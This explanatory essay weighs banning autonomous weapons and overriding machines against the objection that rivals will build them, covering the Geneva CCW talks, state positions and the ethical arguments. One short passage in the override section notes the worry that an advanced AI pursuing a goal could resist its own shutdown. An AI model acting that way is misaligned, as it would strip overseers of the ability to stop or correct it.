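# Whether to ban autonomous weapons and machines that can override people when rivals may still build them

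## What a ban would cover and where the talks stand

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Diplomats call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, and campaigners call them killer robots. Governments have argued about them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to work for two more years on a text whose legal status they have not yet decided.

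Some people think a country or company should refuse to build autonomous weapons whatever anyone else does, and some would also refuse to build any machine that can override a human decision. Critics answer that rivals will build the weapons anyway, and that some machines that overrule people, such as collision-avoidance systems in aircraft, save lives. The strength of each objection depends on which machines a ban covers and who imposes it, and the two sides often talk past each other on these points.

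### What counts as an autonomous weapon

According to Human Rights Watch (2025), once an autonomous weapon is activated, its software identifies a target from sensor data (camera images, radar signatures, heat shapes) and fires or releases its payload without an operator's approval. The person who launched it may know the area and the kind of target, but not which object the weapon will strike or when.

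Military writers sort weapons by where the person stands in this loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, often thousands of kilometres away from it, watches the video feed, chooses the target and fires. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself and a person can only stop it. The Phalanx gun on American and allied warships works this way in its automatic mode, detecting, tracking and shooting at incoming missiles while a sailor watches. With the human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the attack. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the 1990s, circles over an area, searches for radar emissions and dives onto a radar it finds.

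Phalanx and Harpy both meet the definition. A ban on every autonomous weapon would therefore cover Phalanx, a defensive gun that navies have carried since 1980. This is one reason many governments prefer a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict how armed forces use the others.

In September 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the Geneva talks take place, agreed for the first time on a working description of autonomous weapons. According to the chair's explanation, recorded in a machine-made United Nations transcript, the description depends on what a system "is capable of", and the negotiators declined to tie it to a weapon's purpose or primary function. By that test a Phalanx counts even if the crew has switched it to a mode that waits for approval. The description makes an exception for a "specific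 group of targets" that the attackers have picked out themselves, such as one particular formation, but not for a weapon sent to hunt for anything in a class of targets and choose among them itself.

### Four kinds of override

"Override" is an even looser term. In its mildest sense, it means that a machine acts without contradicting anyone's order but too quickly to consult anyone first, as an airbag does.

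A machine can also act against what a person is doing but let the person override it. A car's automatic emergency brake slows the car when the driver is heading for the back of a lorry, and on most cars the driver can cancel the braking with the accelerator or the wheel. Other machines don't allow this. In normal operation, an Airbus airliner's flight computers keep the aircraft within fixed limits of bank and pitch, however hard the pilot pulls on the stick.

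Last, a machine might resist being switched off. Designers of civilian safety equipment do not aim for this. A crude military version is the landmine with an anti-handling device, which explodes when someone tries to disarm it. The larger worry, from writing on advanced AI, is that a system pursuing some goal would treat its own shutdown as an obstacle.

A ban on autonomous weapons would cover machines that attack without asking a person first. Airbags also act without asking, so the objection has to rest on what the machine decides, not on its deciding alone. Only some proposals depend on whether a person can countermand the machine. In a 2022 working paper, China called only a narrow class of weapons "unacceptable", and one of its criteria was that nobody can end the attack once it has begun. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, goes much further and wants to prohibit any autonomous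 weapon that targets people, along with systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

It is harder to argue against all machines that can override people, because ordinary cars and aircraft already override people in every way except by resisting shutdown.

### Four things called a ban

Unilateral restraint means that a state gives up a weapon without a matching promise from its rivals. The arms-race objection is the claim that a ban is futile or dangerous because rivals will build the weapon anyway. It applies fully to unilateral restraint, because one state's decision to give up a weapon doesn't limit what its rivals do.

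A reciprocal ban, usually a treaty, binds both a state and its rivals. The objection that rivals may still build the banned machines then depends on their refusing to sign, or signing and cheating. Whether they would is a question of diplomacy and of verification, the means by which parties check on one another, and the answer can differ from one weapon to another.

A domestic law binds a government's own forces, its companies, or both. To a rival, it looks much like unilateral restraint, but a later government cannot drop it quietly. The legislature can also include exceptions or a way out if rivals go ahead, so the objection that rivals may still build these systems affects how to draft the law as much as whether to pass it. The US Senate's draft rules on autonomous weapons would fall into this category.

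A company's refusal to build these weapons limits a state's arsenal less than any other kind of ban, because the government can still buy from someone else. The rival that matters first is therefore a competing supplier at home. If the firm is hard to replace, its refusal may delay the armed forces or leave them with a worse product. A company's ban is also the easiest to reverse. Google promised in 2018 not to design AI for weapons and dropped the promise in February 2025.

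### The American directive

The United States does not forbid itself autonomous weapons, though many people believe it does. They usually base this belief on Directive 3000.09, a Defense Department policy issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires weapon designs that leave the people in charge "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

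The meaning of that phrase depends mostly on the word "appropriate." The US government explained in a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks that the term is flexible, that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment over the use of force is different from manual control of the weapon. On this view, a commander who sends a weapon into a chosen area against a chosen class of target may have exercised all the judgment the directive requires.

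The directive mainly adds procedure, so the Pentagon can plan an Autonomous Warfare Command without breaking its own rules. Under the 2023 text, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attack, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Because the directive is department policy and not statute, a defense secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress.

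Even the directive's definitions are in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them and complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Geneva negotiators have had similar trouble defining the human role. Campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) want "meaningful human control", which means roughly that people understand a weapon, direct it and can stop it. The Geneva draft of March 2026 used the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported. That wording is closer to the American phrase and, like it, doesn't specify how much control is enough.

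### The talks in Geneva

The CCW dates from 1980 and has five protocols so far, each with rules for one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts was instructed to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The group met for thirty days and adopted a report in early September 2026. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, another machine-made transcript, the report affirms that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons. That law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to limit harm to civilians. The report also calls for control and human judgment in using the weapons, and lists measures to reduce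 risk and keep people accountable.

Delegations gave up a lot to reach consensus. In the same transcript, Brazil, Ireland and Norway regret that the final text lost its references to reliability, predictability and traceability. Norway adds that the text also lost a requirement for people to authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets. The ICRC says a prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons was also removed. Delegations disagreed about what remained, with France and Spain finding the two-tier structure in the report and Cuba regretting its absence. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) cites two diplomatic sources who said that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions.

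The next decision fell to the CCW's review conference, which opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that an expert group negotiate a new protocol over twenty-five days in 2027 and deliver a draft that year. Their text took the September report as its starting point and named no particular prohibitions (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The Peruvian chair of the relevant committee then proposed a slower timetable, with fifteen days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol at the end (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

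Counts of support for binding rules vary because they measure different things:

- Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations by September, 70 of them parties to the CCW.
- Halfway through the conference the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots announced a higher figure under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news service Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one.
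- The campaign's worldwide tally, which Edwards reports, stands at 130 states for a binding instrument, with about a dozen opposed.

Even the lowest of these figures is a majority of the CCW's parties. Under a consensus rule a majority was not enough.

The most detailed account of what happened next is Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and his tone reflects that, but he sets out the sequence precisely. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon the chairs tried a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. During the night this became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a presumption in favour of a protocol, then an instrument with binding and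 non-binding elements and no such presumption. At about two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

The experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. Jurist reports that states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement", while the campaigners called it watered down. The campaigners' view is more accurate. Moving from listing elements of an instrument to writing one is a real change,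 but any party can still block the text, its legal force, or both.

### Where the main states stand

Russia is the most open opponent. According to the United Nations transcript of the September preparatory meeting, its delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions or prohibitions, claimed that the weapons have humanitarian advantages, and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. Russia also said in its opening statement, which appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), that the humanitarian concerns behind such proposals are very often invented.

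The United States sounded much friendlier. Its delegate praised the experts' report, asked for a mandate of several years to work out how existing law applies, and did not speak against a treaty. Other reports show its opposition to one. Le Poidevin quotes a senior diplomat as saying that the American position had hardened over six months towards something like guidelines, and reports that Washington had formally approached at least six countries to win support. According to Jurist, the United States favoured voluntary norms at the conference.

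China told the United Nations meeting that it favours new rules for emerging technologies and asked for a next step that everyone could accept, but it did not call for a binding instrument. Israel said it was ready to keep talking and stressed that the experts' report leaves the form of any outcome open. The campaign counts Israel among the opponents. Turkey said, according to the United Nations transcript, that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

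The large European states want the talks to progress but differ in what they will press for. France, Germany, Italy and Spain, but not Britain, joined Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), made on behalf of 39 parties. A year later, according to the United Nations transcript, France said that the new mandate could be a negotiating mandate but that it would accept whatever could win consensus. Germany spoke of "a meaningful instrument", Italy of negotiating a future instrument, and Spain of "the best possible mandate". Britain asked for a way forward with broad support. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand insisted on binding rules, but none of these five states did.

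Ukraine's position is less clear. It did not sign the 2025 statement or speak in the September session on autonomous weapons. Being at war with Russia gives it obvious reasons to be cautious about giving up a weapon, but its silence does not mean that it opposes a ban.

Supporters of a treaty can get around the consensus rule by using Article 8 of the convention. It lets a majority of the parties, 65 or more, have the UN Secretary-General convene a negotiating conference open to all states (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). By the campaign's own count, there are enough votes to do this. But Singapore, which also hopes for binding rules, told the September meeting that a treaty could hardly be called effective if the states most able to build and use these weapons stayed out.

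## The case for refusing to build them whatever rivals do

A treaty that the strongest military powers ignore may do little good. Some opponents of autonomous weapons think their own country should refuse to build them even if rivals do, much as most people think a country should not torture prisoners just because its enemy does. They argue that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the killings, that being killed by a machine wrongs the victim, that software cannot obey the law of war, and that a force that needs no soldiers gives too much power to whoever controls it.

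These arguments depend on different facts. Some of them would no longer hold if engineers built a weapon that attacked only what its makers said it would attack and made fewer mistakes than a trained soldier.

### Nobody to blame

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the argument from responsibility its standard form in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It recognized what the soldiers were doing and bombed them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when a machine makes the decision.

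Sparrow's main premise is that nobody can fight a just war unless someone can answer for the deaths in it. He says that killing people without anyone being answerable treats them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who decided and why. He also argues on practical grounds that courts cannot deter war crimes if they cannot identify the culprits. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to a weapon that, by its nature, would typically leave nobody to blame for the deaths it causes.

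He then considers three candidates for the blame:

- The programmers are at fault if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong target, and a system that learns from experience will do things they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do.
- The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the victims. The more the machine chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the officer who sent it.
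- The machine cannot take the blame because punishment involves suffering. If a machine could suffer in a way that moved us, it would be a moral person, and sending it to die in a soldier's place would save nobody.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not control what they do, but too immature to be held responsible for it.

Armed forces usually reply that the commander is responsible. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire knows that some shells may land off target, and answers for them if they do. The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly holds, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), that the humans who use a weapon must comply with the law, however sophisticated the weapon is. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, go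 further and suggest "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machines do.

A blank check gives the court someone to try, but it doesn't make that person guilty of a massacre they had no reason to expect. Sparrow would also reject the comparison with artillery, because shells scatter around a point the officer chose, while an autonomous weapon picks the point itself. The user probably won't know that point in advance, as the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns.

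That warning supports the commander reply as much as it weakens it. An officer who launches a weapon without knowing what it will hit is already reckless, and we can blame the officer for that whatever the machine does next. If thorough testing has shown how the weapon behaves, the officer is in much the same position as the gunner. The case is harder when tests gave good reason to trust the weapon and it then did something nobody foresaw. If this is rare, it looks like the kind of accident that Sparrow excuses. Morally, then, the commander reply answers more of his argument than he allows.

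The gap in criminal law is wider. A superior is liable for a subordinate's crime if the superior knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch argues in *Making the Case* (2016) that a robot cannot have criminal intent, so it commits no crime for which its commander could be liable. Victims would also struggle to sue, since American law generally shields both the government and contractors who build weapons to its specifications. Human Rights Watch calls these obstacles insurmountable, which seems too strong. A legislature could make it a crime to deploy an autonomous weapon recklessly, and could pay victims without requiring proof of fault. Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would agree to such payments, and it may be right, but their unwillingness would not make the legal gap impossible to close.

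*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a paper in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, raises a more basic objection by denying that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. It argues that the idea of a machine that really makes decisions but bears no responsibility for them is incoherent. If the machine doesn't really decide, the people who designed and deployed it are responsible. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers is a fair answer to the charge of incoherence, because children do make decisions for which we don't fully blame them. That leaves open whether any weapon resembles a child in this way. Sparrow himself says that the fire-and-forget weapons of 2007 raised no new ethical question.

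He did not expect rivals to hold back. He wrote that once one nation can field weapons that work without human oversight, every nation will have a powerful incentive to do the same. He still concluded that using them would be wrong.

### Death by a process that cannot understand it

The argument from dignity focuses on the victim. Its best-known advocates are Peter Asaro, a philosopher who set it out in 2012, and Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who put it to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 as special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Their premise is that killing a person can be legitimate only if someone has weighed the reasons for and against it, which requires understanding what a life is. Software sorts sensor readings into categories without that understanding, so a person it selects dies without anyone having considered whether they should.

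Asaro compared the decision to kill to a trial. Even if a machine always reached the correct verdict, it would not give the accused what a court owes them. Heyns stressed that automation removes the moment of deliberation in which a person might decide not to fire. A Red Cross expert likewise objects in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) that weapons targeting people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

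The obvious reply is that mines and shells don't understand life either. A gunner can kill someone twenty kilometres away without seeing them. Sparrow has faced this reply too, because he later took up a version of the dignity argument. His *Robots and respect* (2016) accepts that the ethical case for autonomous targeting is stronger in some settings than its critics had admitted, but objects that using these weapons fails to express respect for the enemy. A response in the same journal, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory.

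Opponents can accept the comparison with mines. In his earlier paper, Sparrow counts anti-personnel mines among immoral weapons because nobody who lays them takes responsibility for deciding who dies. Most states have renounced such mines by treaty. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the treaty's definition of a mine. But governments gave up mines mainly because the mines kept maiming farmers and children for years after the fighting stopped, so the treaty is weak evidence that governments accepted an argument about dignity.

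Shells are a harder comparison. The gunner may not see the victim, but an officer decided to fire at that place and time, with some idea of who was there and why they should be attacked. If that decision makes the difference, an autonomous attack is wrong because nobody made one, not because of how the munition works. The argument then applies fully to a drone that spends hours over a town looking for anyone who resembles a fighter, but hardly at all to a weapon that a commander sends against one platoon whose position is known. The Geneva negotiators' exception for a specific group of targets draws roughly the same line.

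Tanks are a problem for the argument from dignity because they have crews. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC would forbid autonomous attacks on people but allow them on objects that are military by nature, including tanks and warships. Yet if killing an infantryman because software selected him wrongs him, it is hard to see why killing a tank driver that way doesn't. The ICRC has a good legal reason for its distinction, since software is less likely to mistake a civilian object for a tank than a civilian for a soldier, but anyone who relies on dignity alone should want a broader ban than the ICRC does.

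They should also be ready to accept more civilian deaths if, as defenders of the weapons claim, machines could fight more lawfully than soldiers. A believer in the dignity argument can reply that how we kill matters as well as how many we kill. This position is coherent, though it would be difficult to defend to the families of the additional civilians killed.

### Whether software can obey the law

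International humanitarian law protects civilians and also fighters who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. In 2016 Human Rights Watch argued that software could not reliably tell these people from legitimate targets, because doing so means judging intentions from clues such as tone of voice, facial expression and posture. Ten years later the Red Cross still finds it hard to picture a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The law also forbids giving "no quarter", or refusing to take prisoners, and using a weapon that cannot recognise surrender may have the same effect.

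The rule of proportionality makes an attack unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The usual test is what a reasonable commander would have decided. Human Rights Watch reports that even some opponents of a ban accept that how much weight to give each is partly an ethical question. There is no set of correct answers for training or testing the software. A commander could set those weights before launch, but a street may be empty at launch and full an hour later. Attackers must call off a strike once it becomes clear that the harm would be excessive. A person can do that over a working data link, but if the weapon is out of contact, compliance depends on its software.

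Critics of a ban have two replies. The first is that the technology will improve. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2016 that it was "not credible to assume a solution will be found" to the problem of judging intentions. That looks much less convincing now that general-purpose AI models can interpret gestures, faces, speech and context in ways that once seemed possible only for people. Making this work through smoke and jamming, against an enemy trying to deceive the sensors, is still a serious problem, and so is proving that it works. But these are engineering problems, and it would be rash to base a permanent ban on the assumption that nobody will solve them.

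The other reply is that armies could use the weapons only where the legal questions are easy, such as against submarines, incoming rockets or isolated targets in a desert. Human Rights Watch points to cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Their defenders also cited a lone target in an empty desert, but armies then used them in populated parts of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. There are signs of a similar drift with autonomous weapons. The ICRC reports that armed forces have generally used them away from civilians, often under supervision, but that limits on locations and targets are loosening.

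The Red Cross proposes restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, which would prevent some of the likely errors. Its example of a target that is not is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. Unlike a tank, the bus stops being a military target once the soldiers get off, and an autonomous weapon sent to attack it might strike after that.

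### Force without soldiers

Governments have always needed people to carry out their violence, and sometimes those people refuse. In August 1991 the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. A government with enough reliable autonomous weapons could use force without relying on people who might refuse. It could also go to war more easily if it risked the lives of few of its own citizens. In a 2023 appeal, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, warned that a perception of lower risk might lower the threshold for conflict, according to the Northeast Herald's *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*. In August 2026 the two again warned of weapons that "make it easier to wage war".

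Autonomous weapons may also spread beyond the militaries they were built for. The ICRC expects that, once anti-personnel autonomous weapons exist, police and security forces may use them too, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. It adds that armed groups, criminals and terrorists could acquire them.

One can object that soldiers are an unreliable check. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general commanding China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead it into Beijing against the protesters. His superiors removed him and the army went in anyway. Missiles and remotely piloted drones, which don't choose their own targets, have also spared many attackers from danger.

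Still, the number of people who must cooperate matters. A remotely piloted drone needs a crew, so a government trying to hold down a hostile city with drones would need many willing operators. Autonomous weapons might need only a small staff of technicians and commanders, and it's easier to find fifty loyal people than five thousand. Better engineering increases this risk, because a more dependable weapon is also more useful to someone planning a coup. The argument hardly applies to a ship's missile defences, which can't control a crowd.

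### What the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and the pope want

The most prominent opponents mostly ask for a treaty. Guterres and Spoljaric want binding rules that prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people. PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* notes that they are not calling for a blanket ban. After the November conference, the ICRC (2026) said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. A few days later, Spoljaric (2026) told the UN Security Council in *ICRC president* that no weapon or technology should put the fighting beyond human control.

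Human Rights Watch has narrowed its demand. In 2016 it called for an absolute ban on fully autonomous weapons and urged each state to pass its own prohibition and to join a treaty. Its current page on the subject, *Killer Robots*, describes a campaign for a treaty to "prohibit and restrict" autonomous weapons. In September 2026 it welcomed a draft based on both prohibitions and regulations, in a statement to the *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

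Pope Leo XIV comes closest to outright refusal. In his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, he wrote that nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes" (Human Rights Watch, *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war*, 2026). On 30 October he said that people have a responsibility to guide AI and, when necessary, to reject its applications (Silverman, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, 2026). He also urged the states meeting in Geneva to move towards a ban. In its paper for that meeting, the Vatican asked for a moratorium, a binding treaty and a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people (InfoVaticana, *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas*, 2026).

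None of this is a call for one country to disarm alone. But Guterres and Spoljaric call the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line", and the pope's rule on delegating lethal force has no exception for states with armed rivals. If they are right, crossing that line is wrong whether or not anyone has signed a treaty.

### Which objections survive a better weapon

Better technology could answer most of the legal argument. Software might come to recognise a surrender more reliably than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier does. Better technology could also answer much of the responsibility argument if it made machines more predictable, but a machine that was cleverer and harder to predict would make Sparrow's problem worse. Technology could only partly help with proportionality, because engineers can improve estimates of civilian deaths but cannot discover how many deaths destroying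 a bridge would justify.

Objections that better technology could answer are reasons to delay using autonomous weapons until they improve. The law of war binds a state even if its enemy breaks it, so no state may use a weapon that cannot tell a surrendering soldier from one who is still fighting. But a state may keep developing the weapon, and a rival's progress is a reason to work faster. Once the weapon meets the law's requirements, the objection no longer applies. Better technology could also answer the complaint that autonomous weapons do more harm than soldiers. That complaint also depends on what rivals build, because anyone who counts harms must include the harm of losing a war.

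Concern for dignity, by contrast, can support refusing to build these weapons whatever rivals do. If it wrongs a conscript to die because a machine picked him out, the wrong is no smaller because his government decided to build similar machines, a decision in which he probably had no say. Similarly, the rule against torture protects a prisoner even if his own side tortures. Greater accuracy would not remove the objection. Only a machine that understood death as people do would remove it, and that machine might have a claim not to be sent to war.

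The argument about power would also still hold if the machines were better engineered, but it supports unconditional refusal less directly because it depends on consequences. A country that gave up autonomous weapons and then lost to a dictatorship that had them would not have spared its citizens from living under them. The argument is more convincing against weapons meant for use at home, since a rival's drone fleet is no reason for a government to give its own police machines that hunt people.

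The unconditional case therefore rests mainly on dignity, the most disputed of the four arguments. It is strongest against weapons that search for people and attack them without anyone deciding that those people should die, and it is no reason to give up using a Phalanx to shoot down missiles.

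## The case for building them because rivals will

A government could accept that letting a machine choose whom to kill wrongs the victim, and still doubt that it can defend its citizens without such machines. People usually express this doubt by saying that rivals will build them anyway, which can mean any of three things. Speakers often shift between these meanings.

### Futility, disadvantage and selection

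The futility argument is that a ban will not stop rivals. It assumes that rivals decide what to build regardless of what we do or promise, and that the ban is meant to stop them. It is strongest against unilateral restraint, weaker against a treaty that rivals might keep, and irrelevant to someone who refuses on grounds of conscience.

The argument from disadvantage is that a side that abstains from building autonomous weapons will lose battles or fail to deter an attack. This assumes that the weapons give an edge and that the abstainer can't make up for it with more missiles, better jamming or drones flown by people. The argument applies equally to unilateral restraint and a domestic law, but it applies to a company's refusal only if the company is hard to replace. A treaty that everyone kept would create less of a disadvantage, though a country short of soldiers might still give up more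 than a populous rival.

The selection argument, which applies only to treaties, is that a treaty disarms only the states that obey the law. It depends on some parties cheating, the others failing to notice or being unable to respond, and law-abiding states staying in the treaty anyway. The last condition is doubtful, since arms treaties usually let a party withdraw.

The case for building autonomous weapons because rivals will depends on the disadvantage a state would face without them. If the weapons were useless, a state would have no reason to build them just because its rivals did. A treaty might not remove the disadvantage, because competition favors states that build the weapons anyway.

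### Cheaters, definitions and democracies

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09, argued in TIME in 2017 that a ban on autonomous weapons could give the advantage to those who broke it. More than a hundred heads of robotics and AI firms had just asked the United Nations for protection from these weapons. Scharre replied that they could not halt their own industry, because a single company that broke ranks would carry the technology forward. Hobby drones costing a few hundred dollars could already follow moving objects and avoid obstacles by themselves. States face the same problem, but a state that complies while others cheat may lose a war rather than some profits. Scharre wrote that if autonomous weapons proved decisive, a treaty that disarmed only the law-abiding would be "the worst of all possible worlds".

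Scharre listed weapons that states had given up, and thought bans were easier when a weapon brings little military benefit. He described a security dilemma in which every country may be better off without autonomous weapons, but restraint requires cooperation. His argument counts against one country giving them up alone and against a treaty that cheaters can ignore, but it does not rule out a treaty that the main powers would have reason to keep.

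The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the US Congress set up in 2018, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons in its 2021 final report. In the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners argued that because states had not agreed on a definition, a treaty might be too vague or might constrain weapons the United States already had. They also argued that nobody could check compliance without access to other countries' code. Promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", they wrote, so the treaty would mainly put pressure on the United States and its democratic allies. They added that if allies joined without the United States, allied forces would find it harder to fight alongside American ones.

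The worry about Russia and China has not weakened, but the complaint about definitions has weakened somewhat since the parties in Geneva agreed on a working description in September 2026.

The commission also rejected a rule that a person must authorise every step of an attack, calling it "neither realistic nor desirable". Commanders might get round such a rule by using unguided weapons, which could do more harm to civilians. The commissioners wanted a person to authorise an attack on a target or group of targets, and the machine could then complete it. They thought a weapon loitering in a city might need fresh authorisation more often than one under the sea. Their position was much more cautious than "opposed a ban" suggests, and they were open to regulating particular technologies once states could verify compliance.

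In *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*, Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state, objected to the campaign's framing. He complained that the term "killer robots" makes people think of the *Terminator* films and prejudges the debate. Some sea mines recognise the sound of an enemy submarine, and some artillery rounds scan the ground for the shape of a tank turret. Ford thought the judgment people exercise when they design and deploy a weapon may matter more than their control over it when it fires. Like other defenders of the weapons, he would accept their use where few civilians are at risk.

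Ford argued that under a ban, "the rules would work best where you needed them the least". Russia and Syria had used chemical weapons while belonging to a convention that has its own inspectors. Public campaigns can sway democratic governments but have little influence over Beijing or Moscow, so a successful campaign might disarm only the democracies.

Ford does not reconcile the selection claim with his expectation that many technically advanced states, including responsible ones, would stay out of any ban. If the United States stayed out, it would keep its weapons. The claim therefore gives a smaller ally, which might sign while a hostile neighbour did not, more reason for caution than it gives the United States.

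### Seconds, swarms and broken links

The claim that countries without autonomous weapons would be at a disadvantage rests mostly on speed. An anti-ship missile flying just below the speed of sound covers about 300 metres a second. A Phalanx gun can engage it only over the last couple of kilometres, which leaves about seven seconds. The gun has an automatic mode because a sailor who has to read a screen, decide and press a button may use up most of that time, and a second missile may be close behind.

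The problem gets worse when many drones attack at once. Suppose an operator needs ten seconds to check each drone and approve a shot. A hundred drones arriving together would keep that operator busy for almost seventeen minutes, by which time the attack would be over. The defender can add operators, but that costs more than it costs the attacker to add drones. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Russia used about 5,300 drones of the Iranian Shahed type and 222 missiles in its air campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025.

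An attacker has a different problem, which is staying in contact with its own weapons. Most drones need a continuous link to an operator who flies them, identifies the target and decides to strike. Jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can break the link, and most drones then crash or drift off course. A drone that can find its target without help keeps going. It also needs fewer people to operate it. Bondar and Mande count three to six people behind a typical strike by one small piloted drone.

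A defender who waits for human approval acts too late, and an attacker who needs it loses drones to jamming. An enemy that doesn't require approval has neither problem, so other things being equal, it will defeat a force that does.

The argument is sound within limits, but the need for speed and the threat of jamming support different weapons. Defenders have the least time to react to missiles and drones, and a weapon that shoots these down attacks munitions rather than people. A ban on targeting people would therefore still allow such defences, and even the Red Cross would allow autonomous attacks on objects that are military by nature. Jamming gives more support to offensive weapons with no human in the loop. Yet an operator can often choose the target before the link fails and let the drone fly the last stretch by itself. Target recognition and navigation aids of this kind are already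 routine in Ukraine, where both armies also fly drones on fibre-optic cables, which jammers cannot affect. Full autonomy is needed only to search beyond the reach of any link for targets that nobody has yet seen.

In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that autonomy helps militaries make fast decisions and operate where communications fail. But it asks Congress to set a minimum level of human involvement in lethal decisions, and argues that military effectiveness requires one.

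### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech in Quantico, Virginia. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the American military's twelfth combatant command and that a four-star officer would lead it. Hegseth also wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers over budgets, purchasing and careers that the Army or Navy has.

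A team called Project Agincourt, led by Owen West and Max Strasiser, is preparing the command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the timetable they issued on 30 November. They aim to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December, send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January, and reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but West and Strasiser wrote that Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass it.

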